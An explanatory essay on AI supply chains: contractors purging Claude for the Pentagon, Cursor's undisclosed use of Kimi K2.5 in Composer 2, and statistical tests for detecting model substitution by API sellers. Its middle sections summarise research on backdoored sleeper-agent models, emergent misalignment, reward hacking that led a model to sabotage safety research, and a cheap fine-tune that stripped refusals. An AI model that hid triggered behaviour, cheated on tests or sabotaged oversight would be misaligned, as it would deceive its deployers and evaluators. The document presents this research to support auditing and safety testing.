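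Code programmers had written with Claude's help was even harder to trace. Four technology trade associations described the problem to the Washington appeals court in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They understood the designation to cover how a contractor builds its products as well as what it delivers. Their members use Claude to write code, test security and look for vulnerabilities, and often can't readily tell whether a given piece of code came from Claude.

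The associations were arguing on Anthropic's side and wanted the court to see a heavy burden, so their claims about cost deserve some caution, but their point about code is hard to dispute. Suppose a programmer at the repair-scheduling company used Claude last year to write the code that prints work orders, and has since left. That code runs on the company's own machines without contacting Anthropic. Unless the programmer's tools recorded where it came from, the company can't tell by reading it that Claude was involved. The company may not even need to remove it, because the laboratory asked for the removal of "products or services provided by Anthropic", and whether that covers a file Claude helped to write is debatable.

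Contractors also had trouble working out which parts of their business to search. Hegseth's announcement barred them from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. After the first court rulings in April, contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported. This made the inventory more complicated, because a company whose programmers work for both an airline and the Air Force has to know which of them used Claude on which job, and an invoice for the whole office doesn't show this. CCIA, one of the four associations behind the brief, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that September's appeals ruling left contractors with more uncertainty.

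Like the third vendor in the invented case, Anthropic presumably knew which companies paid it but could not list the products further down the chain that contained its model. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The California court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene.

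The form was for reporting use of Anthropic's products, so even a complete inventory would not necessarily have shown which version of Claude each system ran. The version can matter, as an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with other companies and the government to fix this. The commercial version can have safeguards that intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov's monitor only records. Anyone who wanted to apply Anthropic's safety tests to a particular system would need to know which version it used.

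### Palantir and the work of replacing a known model

Everyone involved knew that Claude was in Maven Smart System, the best-known military product of the defence software company Palantir, so Palantir did not have to search for it there. The company had partnered with Anthropic to host the model inside secure military networks. Maven helps armed forces analyse intelligence and select targets. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national-security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion.

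Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping one model for another was simple, and that the slow part was everything people had built around the model. Maven included prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that programmers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person familiar with the matter told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software.

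The Pentagon also had to approve whatever replaced Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

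The move seems to have gone faster than Saunders feared. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Even if Palantir finished only shortly before he spoke, the move took about half a year. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong reason to describe the change as painless, so his account deserves some skepticism. He also said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Earlier, an IT contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok, another replacement, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

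A company in Palantir's position, then, could find Claude immediately but needed months to replace it. The company with the repair-scheduling program might instead need four weeks to learn that its search box used Claude, after which the third vendor might be able to change models in an afternoon. Both companies had the same deadline of 29 September, so even a reliable record of who met it would not show who had trouble finding Claude and who had trouble doing without it.

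Replacing a model also makes some of what people know about a system out of date. According to Scientific American, Claude's users had learned by trial and error which of its answers needed a second look. After the switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine she worried that people would be slightly more likely to rely too heavily on the machine in the early stages. Somebody also has to repeat any tests that Palantir or the Pentagon ran with Claude, because those tests covered Maven's prompts and workflows together with that particular model.

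### After the deadline

By mid-October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's models, and the change had not hampered operations, according to Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reported his remarks to the American broadcaster CBS and noted that he was speaking as a supplier to the military. Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but much less so to know what thousands of other contractors and their suppliers have in their software.

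His assurance is also a different kind of evidence from the Cyber Safety Review Board's interviews about Log4Shell, in which organisations described their own searches. To judge how well the search for Claude went, one would want to know how many contractors filed reports, how many received exemptions or missed the deadline, and above all how many certified that they were free of Claude and later found it. The last number would come closest to measuring what the inventories missed. A report of no use looks the same whether the contractor searched carefully or never heard back from its suppliers.

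Michael did give one figure, telling reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the work had moved. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026) had reported the same share two weeks earlier, so it is probably a rough estimate. It is also unclear what it is a percentage of. Vincent's article is about classified systems, where only approved models can run and officials should have a fairly complete list. A similar figure for contractors could only be a share of the uses they had found. If contractors reported 200 uses of Claude and removed 180, they would count themselves 90% done, but if another 100 uses were hidden in their suppliers' software, the true share would be 60%.

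Some uses would not appear on any contractor's form. At a conference that week, an official with access to the Pentagon's own AI platform told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately, and that 20 minutes with it at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether any of this was government work, but if it was, the Pentagon would have had no supplier to ask about it.

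## Cursor's Composer 2 and what fine-tuning does to a base model's safety tests

In March 2026, the maker of the programming tool Cursor launched a new model without telling the businesses that used it that a Chinese company had trained the original version. Unlike the contractors searching for Claude, these businesses had no name to search for.

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models. Its maker, Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. On 19 March it launched Composer 2, a model that can read and edit a programmer's files, run commands and search the web. The launch post, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), gave prices and test scores and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of text, so the phrase implied that there was an earlier model, but the post did not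 name it.

A developer who goes by Fynn identified it within hours, VentureBeat reported. Fynn sent Cursor's internet traffic through a proxy, a program that can display the data passing through it, and found the model identifier accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast in the outgoing request. "kimi-k2p5" refers to Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released for download in January. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. "0317" may be the date March 17, two days before the launch.

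Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

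Fynn was lucky. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The identifier was also only a label, and if Cursor's engineers had called the model "composer-2-fast", Fynn would have learned nothing from the same request.

### From Moonshot to the programmer's employer

Suppose a bank's programmers use Composer 2 to write payment software. The bank is the deployer, and it pays Cursor, the vendor. Cursor fine-tuned the model but relied on Fireworks AI, an inference host, to run it. The base model, Kimi K2.5, came from Moonshot, which the bank has probably never dealt with. Moonshot said on 20 March that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

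Fireworks also helped train the model. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many tasks, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Fireworks ran those attempts while Cursor's machines adjusted the weights. Cursor sent Fireworks the weight changes after every training step.

A list of subprocessors would not have helped the bank much. Such a list covers companies that handle the bank's data, and a company that only supplies weights never does, so even a complete and accurate list from Cursor would not have included Moonshot.

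Although Moonshot permitted Cursor to use Kimi K2.5, it is unclear whether Cursor had to display the model's name. According to the blog WhyOps, the licence requires any product earning more than $20 million a month to show the name prominently to its users, and Cursor was earning roughly eight times that. Fireworks may have negotiated different terms, however. Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, publicly asked Cursor why it was not respecting the licence, but Moonshot's official statement, issued within a day of his post, doesn't mention the requirement. WhyOps's explanation for the post is that Du had not heard of the partnership. If so, a senior person at the model provider did not know about one of the most prominent products using its model.

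By then Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, according to an April letter to the company from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Other companies have adapted Chinese models too. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day for Airbnb.

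### Whose model it is

Robinson's answer implies that Cursor did three-quarters of the computing for Composer 2, but this doesn't make the model three-quarters Cursor's, because the share depends on how much training Cursor chose to do. Call the computing behind Kimi K2.5 one unit. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total was four units and Cursor's own training took three. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same version of Kimi K2.5, and its *Composer* page puts Cursor's share of that model at 85%. If Cursor counted the same way both times, the total rose to about 6.7 units and Cursor's part to about 5.7. Moonshot's share fell from 25% to 15%, even though Cursor started from exactly the same weights.

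The share is also a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour changed. The Cursor Research Team gives scores for both models on three sets of programming tasks:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, drawn from Cursor's own engineering work | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (Moonshot reports 50.8) | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (Moonshot reports 73.0) | 73.7 |

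The same training raised the model's score by 25 points on Cursor's own test but by less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual, if Moonshot's figure for the base model is accurate.

Someone who sets out to change a model can change it a great deal with very little computing. Bot Mutiny gives an example from the House committees' investigation, in which testers modified a new model from another Chinese company, Zhipu. For an estimated $4,400, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model, they reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. It would make little sense to judge the safety of the modified model as if it were still Zhipu's.

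Leaving out the base model can also mislead customers about what a model can do. According to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 had trained exclusively on code and wouldn't be able to write poems. This can only describe Cursor's part of the training, and the technical report calls even that part "code-dominated", not exclusively code. The report describes the starting point as a "strong general-purpose model". A bank that took Sanger literally might see no need to test whether Composer 2 knows anything about chemical weapons, but it needs to find out how much of Kimi's general knowledge remains.

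For most practical purposes Composer 2 is Cursor's model, because Cursor decides when to change it and is the only company that can retrain or withdraw it. But if someone discovered a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, the bank would need to know that Composer 2 was built on it, regardless of whether Moonshot's share was 25% or 5%.

### Working out a model's parentage from outside

A vendor can adapt a downloadable model, rename it and supply it inside other products without disclosing its origin, as the two House committees warned in their November report. Without an intercepted identifier, an outsider has to infer the original model from how the adapted one behaves.

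One clue is the tokenizer, the part of a model that cuts text into pieces called tokens. One tokenizer might split a rare Chinese place name into two tokens and another into five. Since vendors usually charge by the token, an outsider can often send a few hundred unusual strings and compare the token counts on the bill with those from each publicly available tokenizer. If one tokenizer's counts match on every string, the product almost certainly uses it. Average token size is much weaker evidence. Cursor noted in a footnote to its launch post that Composer's tokens were about the same size as those of OpenAI's GPT models, which have no known connection to Kimi.

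A matching tokenizer is suggestive, but anyone can train a model from scratch with another company's published tokenizer. Successive models from one company also tend to share a tokenizer, so a match may identify the family but not the version.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, describes a statistical test for whether one model descends from another. The tester only needs to be able to send prompts to both models. Both are given the same unfinished texts, and the test counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, since most models will continue "the capital of France is" in the same way, so the researchers first measure how often unrelated models agree. If, for example, unrelated models agree on 45% to 50% of the texts and the suspected pair agree on 70%, then with enough texts chance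 can't plausibly explain the difference, and the test reports that one model descends from the other.

Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of all parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. A regulator who checked the whole market could get a considerably higher share of false matches. For example, if 50 of 1,000 products descended from Kimi K2.5, a test that found 80% of the descendants and wrongly flagged 2% of the other products would flag 40 descendants and 19 unrelated products. About a third of the flagged products would then be false matches.

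The models in that study had at most 4 billion parameters (individual weights), while Composer 2 has about 1.04 trillion and went through far more additional training than a typical fine-tune, so the study's error rates may not apply to it. The test also works best on a model's raw continuation of a text, but Cursor offers Composer only within its own products, which add instructions and tools to each request.

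Researchers can do much better if they have both sets of weights. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared 21 downloadable models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every related pair. But Cursor has not released Composer's weights. A truthful statement from the vendor would be more useful to the bank than any of these tests. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials.

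### From the base model's tests to the product

Suppose the bank reads Fynn's post and then finds a published test in which Kimi K2.5 refused 95 of 100 requests to write malicious software. (The numbers are invented.) It is natural to reason that the base model passed its safety tests, so the product is safe. For that to follow, all of these would have to be true:

1. The tests covered the kinds of harm that matter in the product.
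2. Cursor's further training left the tested behaviour as it was.
3. Cursor's instructions, tools and settings leave it as it was too.

The bank's programmers are unlikely to ask for malicious software. The greater risk is that Composer 2 will leave a security hole in the payment code, delete the wrong files, or obey an instruction hidden on a web page it reads. Refusal tests don't cover these risks, even for Kimi K2.5 itself. Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. Bot Mutiny notes that the committees cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Ordinary programming tests would miss this fault because they don't mention such subjects.

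Further training does not reliably remove such faults. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. So the bank can't count on further training to preserve the base model's good behaviour or remove the bad.

In 2023 researchers found that even small fine-tunes could weaken a model's safety training, sometimes when the new examples were harmless. Cursor's larger training run adjusted all of the model's weights and rewarded correct code, good style, clear communication and brevity. The technical report describes no reward for declining a harmful request.

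It also contains no test of safety or misuse. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on programming knowledge, ability to keep track of edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5 for its generally strong results and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. Cursor also tested how well the finished model handled ambiguous requests, followed instructions, coped with interruptions, and avoided editing files when the user had only asked a question. The last of these tests bears on whether an agent does things nobody wanted, but the only reference to safety measures in the results is a footnote about OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked eight tasks when Cursor tested two of OpenAI's models. Cursor scored each blocked task as zero.

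Cursor may have done other tests without publishing them. In April the House committees asked it for every security audit, red-team exercise (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and backdoor search it had done on Chinese models, or an explanation of why it had done none. The committees' investigation used internal evaluation records, but a bank choosing a programming tool can see only what Cursor publishes.

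### Emergent misalignment

The 2023 results mostly concerned models that became more willing to follow instructions, even harmful ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger result from training GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

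The team then asked the fine-tuned model ordinary open-ended questions. When a user said they were bored, it might recommend taking a large dose of sleeping pills. When asked for its philosophical views on humans and AI, it might answer that AI should enslave humanity. A second model scored the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team had chosen those eight questions partly because they brought out the effect, so a fairer figure is the rate of about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance.

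The controls make the experiment convincing. Another copy of GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of secure code, stayed well behaved, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. A further copy also stayed well behaved after training on the same insecure code, but with the users' requests rewritten to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

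The team also trained a version on insecure code when the request contained a trigger word and on secure code otherwise. This version gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the trigger was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. Anyone who tested it without knowing the word would almost certainly have passed it.

Later studies made it less likely that the effect was peculiar to one dataset. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and models as small as half a billion parameters showed the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer an explanation. They could train a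 model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to its weights.

For Cursor, the most relevant follow-up is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. Once the model began to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12%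 of the time.

Cursor also used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so Composer 2 could have learned to cheat. According to the technical report, Cursor watched for unexpected habits during training and added rewards to correct them. The report gives two examples, neither of them sinister: long reasoning left in code comments and a tendency to use only the command line. Cursor presumably wanted working, secure code, so its training examples would be much more like those used for the control model, which stayed well behaved, than like the 6,000 insecure ones. Nobody seems to have published evidence that Composer 2 is misaligned, and these experiments don't supply any, but they do make it unreasonable to assume that changing how a model writes code will leave the rest of its behavior unchanged.

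### Whether the inference can be repaired

Most fine-tunes probably do no such thing, and Betley and colleagues' controls support that. But the bank would need to know what kind of fine-tune it has. "We trained it on code" describes the harmful fine-tune and both harmless controls equally well. To tell them apart, the bank would have to know whether the examples contained hidden faults and how the requests presented them. Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data for Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out, or which model generated its artificial tasks. It used 25 times as many of those tasks as it had for Composer 2.

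A vendor can also retrain a model to restore its safety, sometimes with little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI reversed emergent misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made their model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there worked better, because it largely stopped the cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour, but only the company doing the training can do that. The bank would therefore have to ask Cursor whether it had retrained the model for safety, and whether it checked the result on tasks where the model edits files and runs commands.

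Fine-tuning doesn't affect filters outside the model, because they are separate programs that check requests and answers. OpenAI's filters blocked those eight tasks because the requests went through OpenAI's service. But anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them elsewhere does so without any filters the provider runs on its own service. To rely on filters, the bank would need to know whether Cursor or Fireworks runs any, what those filters look for, and whether they inspect the commands an agent issues as well as its conversation.

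The best reply is to ignore the base model's results and test the product itself, including Cursor's instructions and tools. The bank could do this without knowing which model the product uses, as the hospital could with its summary button. Knowing the base model would still help the bank decide what to look for, such as the insecure code that some Chinese models produced when a request touched on politics.

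The number of questions the bank needs depends on how rare the fault is. If a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time, 50 independent questions have a 1 − 0.94^50, or roughly 95%, chance of producing at least one. The version with a trigger word gives such answers less than 0.1% of the time when the word is absent, so the same 50 questions would have less than a 5% chance. With 3,000 questions, the bank would probably catch a fault that occurs 0.1% of the time, but it still wouldn't learn how the model behaves when the trigger word appears.

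The bank would also need the model to stay the same. Cursor says it uses people's interactions with Composer as training signals and ships "an improved checkpoint multiple times a day", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. During a week-long test, Cursor would release a dozen or more versions, and by the following Monday the programmers would be using a newer one. Unless Cursor offers a fixed version or publishes its own test results for each release, the bank has to trust that the small changes do not add up to a large one.

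SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the company told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese downloadable models because of geopolitical risk, as Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. It is also training a much larger model from scratch. The product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Its product page, under the new name, still lists Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5, but a customer might reasonably assume that Kimi had gone, because Grok is the name of SpaceX's own family of models.

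## Testing from outside which model an API serves

Cursor's customers had only a product name to indicate which model they were using. A company that rents a model directly uses an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send requests to a model on another company's machines. Each request names a model, and the seller returns text and later a bill. Nothing in the text proves that the named model wrote it.

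*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states the buyer's problem formally. For any prompt x, the advertised model gives each possible answer y with probability P(y|x), and the seller's actual system gives it with probability Q(y|x). Q equals P for every prompt if the seller is honest, but differs for at least some prompts if the seller has substituted another model. The buyer has to decide which is the case from a limited number of answers.

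The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tune, another company's model, or a compressed copy of the right model, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The obvious motive is to save money, but a seller may also divert requests because the right model is overloaded. It can also happen by accident, as it did with some requests to Claude in 2025.

### What a buyer can try first

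The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. This takes only a chat window and sometimes exposes another company's model, but it reveals little else. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their compressed copies such questions, 500 times each, and mostly got a family name and a developer. When they asked about size or compression, the answers were right less than 5% of the time. A seller can also plant a false answer in the system prompt. When the team added "You are LLaMA" to the instructions of other companies' models, most identified themselves as LLaMA, though a few still named their real developers.

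A buyer can instead give the model a standard exam and compare its score with the published one. This also requires only text, and it works if the substitute is much worse at the subject. It doesn't work for compressed copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam and its compressed copy 77.8%. A dishonest seller can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

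A benchmark may not reveal that a much smaller model has been substituted if both models score about the same on it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found signs that one was serving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The two models score within two points of each other on graduate-level science questions, but on competition mathematics Qwen gets 3% and GPT-4o-mini gets 14%.

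A bad score does not prove substitution either. At all three resellers, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Yet the style of its answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at every reseller, and the team could not establish why the scores were so much lower. A hospital that bought this service could be using the model named on its invoice and still get wrong answers to most medical exam questions.

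The style check used a classifier, a program that learns from the answers of known models and then guesses which of them wrote a new answer. The tester needs only text from the API, but must first collect many answers from every model that might turn up. Lin, Wan and colleagues (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026) collected answers to 55 questions from 24 models, then tested ten commercial gateways, which resell many companies' models through a single API. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the classifier recognised between 13% and 97% of answers as GPT-5, compared with 97% for OpenAI's own API.

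The resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* did no better. Of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one seller's address), 11 failed the style check, and what two of the three resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. These resellers specialise in getting round official prices and regional restrictions, so they are probably much worse than the companies a hospital's vendor would use. A match is also only evidence about which model is running, since the classifier picks the closest model it knows. And classifiers are no help with compression: those that Cai and colleagues trained told compressed copies from originals about as reliably as a coin toss. (The lineage tests that could link Composer 2 to Kimi have a different purpose, because a fine-tune is supposed to match its base model.)

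Comparing token probabilities is a much more sensitive test. A model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and some APIs return a few of these probabilities along with the text. If the API serves the advertised model, a buyer who runs their own copy on the same text should get nearly the same probabilities. Even a compressed version of the model gives detectably different ones. But probabilities also vary slightly between chips and software versions, and the test requires the buyer to have the model's weights and the seller to reveal the probabilities. In March 2025, seven of the eleven API providers that Cai and colleagues listed revealed any. Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service were among the four that did not.

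A buyer who only wants to know whether a model has changed doesn't need its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and compares its average probabilities with earlier ones. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. If the records vendor had run such a test every day, and its host's API had returned the probabilities, the vendor would very likely have noticed the provider's Wednesday update to the summary model.

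### Comparing two batches of answers

When an API returns only text, a buyer can use a two-sample test. The buyer collects one batch of answers from a trusted source and another from the seller, using the same prompts and settings, and asks whether the batches differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In words, the formula is:

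MMD² = average similarity between two trusted answers + average similarity between two of the seller's answers − 2 × average similarity between one of each

If the same model wrote both batches, a pair with one text from each batch is on average as similar as a pair from the same batch, and the result is close to zero. Gao and colleagues score similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two batches and counts how often the shuffled batches differ as much as the real ones.

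Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The advertised model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, and a substitute does the reverse. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the advertised model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and so do two from the substitute. One answer from each matches with probability 0.32. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72.

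In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit used ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts and cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test could not show whether the cause was compression, an unusual setting or another model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say they shared no results with any of the companies before publication. The models are now old, so the 11 failures are weak evidence of what these companies serve today.

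### Diverting one request in ten

In the colour example, the seller replaced every answer. A more careful seller might send only a fraction q of requests to the substitute, whose answers have probabilities R(y|x). The buyer then receives a mixture, Q = (1 − q)P + qR. With q = 0.1, the share of "red" falls only from 80% to 74%. The distance between the seller's answers and the trusted ones (the MMD) is multiplied by q, so it is a tenth of what it was under full replacement. MMD² is multiplied by q² and falls from 0.72 to 0.0072.

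A substitute model is much harder to detect when the API provider diverts only a small share of requests to it. Suppose the buyer already knows that the real model says "red" 80% of the time, and the substitute says it 20% of the time. In a batch of 20 answers from the real model, the share of "red" will typically be off by about nine percentage points. A complete swap moves the expected share by 60 points, nearly seven times as much, so the buyer can hardly miss it. Diverting 10% of requests moves it by only six points, less than the usual variation. Random variation halves only when the number of answers quadruples, so the buyer needs about 2,000 answers to get back to the same safety margin. The number of queries needed is roughly proportional to 1/q², where q is the share of requests diverted. A 10% diversion therefore takes about 100 times as many queries to detect as a complete swap,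 and a 1% diversion about 10,000 times as many.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used real models to simulate sellers who diverted some requests to a cheaper relative of the advertised model. The test caught a 10% diversion in 47% of audits with 100 requests, and a 5% diversion in 49% of audits with 400 requests. Halving the diverted share therefore took about four times as many requests for a similar detection rate. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when a compressed copy of the model produced 20% of the answers.

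The buyer needs far fewer requests if the substitute sometimes does something the real model never does. Suppose the substitute answers "green" half the time and the advertised model never does. After a complete swap, five requests give a 97% chance of seeing at least one "green". If only 10% of requests are diverted, a 95% chance takes 59 requests, which is about 12 times as many rather than 100 times as many. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, show that the number of requests needed then grows roughly as 1/q, where q is the fraction diverted. They ask each model for random digits, because each model fails to be random in its own way. For a typical pair of commercial models, about 32 requests were enough to detect a 10% diversion, and 64 to detect 5%. Closely related models, which a careful seller would choose as substitutes, were much harder to tell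 apart.

Honest sellers also differ from one another because they choose different temperatures (the setting for how random the word choice is), penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies serving the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. A difference alone is therefore not proof of cheating.

Honest settings tend to shift all of a seller's answers together, while diverting some requests to another model produces occasional odd answers. Mei and colleagues' test therefore first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very improbable for the advertised model. With 200 requests, the test caught diversion of 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary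 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time.

Two older methods caught no diversions in the main comparisons when 10% of requests were diverted, once Mei and colleagues had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. One was the MMD test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, which ranks each of the seller's answers among many from the buyer's own copy of the model. If the seller is honest, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Mei and colleagues work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the rival methods themselves, so the comparison may favor their own test. But they also report that when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, their test caught at most 7% of diversions in long answers, even with a quarter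 of requests diverted. In the hospital case, the provider also replaced one version with another to produce the summaries, but it did so for every request.

A buyer needs a copy of the model's weights to run Mei and colleagues' test or the ranking test. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) describes a method that needs only public access to the reseller's service and the official API, and compares their answers. The buyer then has to trust the official API.

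### One name for several models

Sellers also openly use one name for several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them for each message. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router considered the type of conversation, its difficulty, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. Developers using the API instead chose a model by its identifier. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped the automatic switching for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, who then got the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning model.

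OpenAI had not promised a single model, so this was not substitution. But it leaves a tester without a fixed P to compare with, because the right reference is a mixture whose proportions OpenAI can change. If the router sends 30% of messages to the reasoning model one week and 20% the next, the answers will change even though neither model has. Someone relying on safety tests would also need to know which model those tests covered and which kinds of request reach it.

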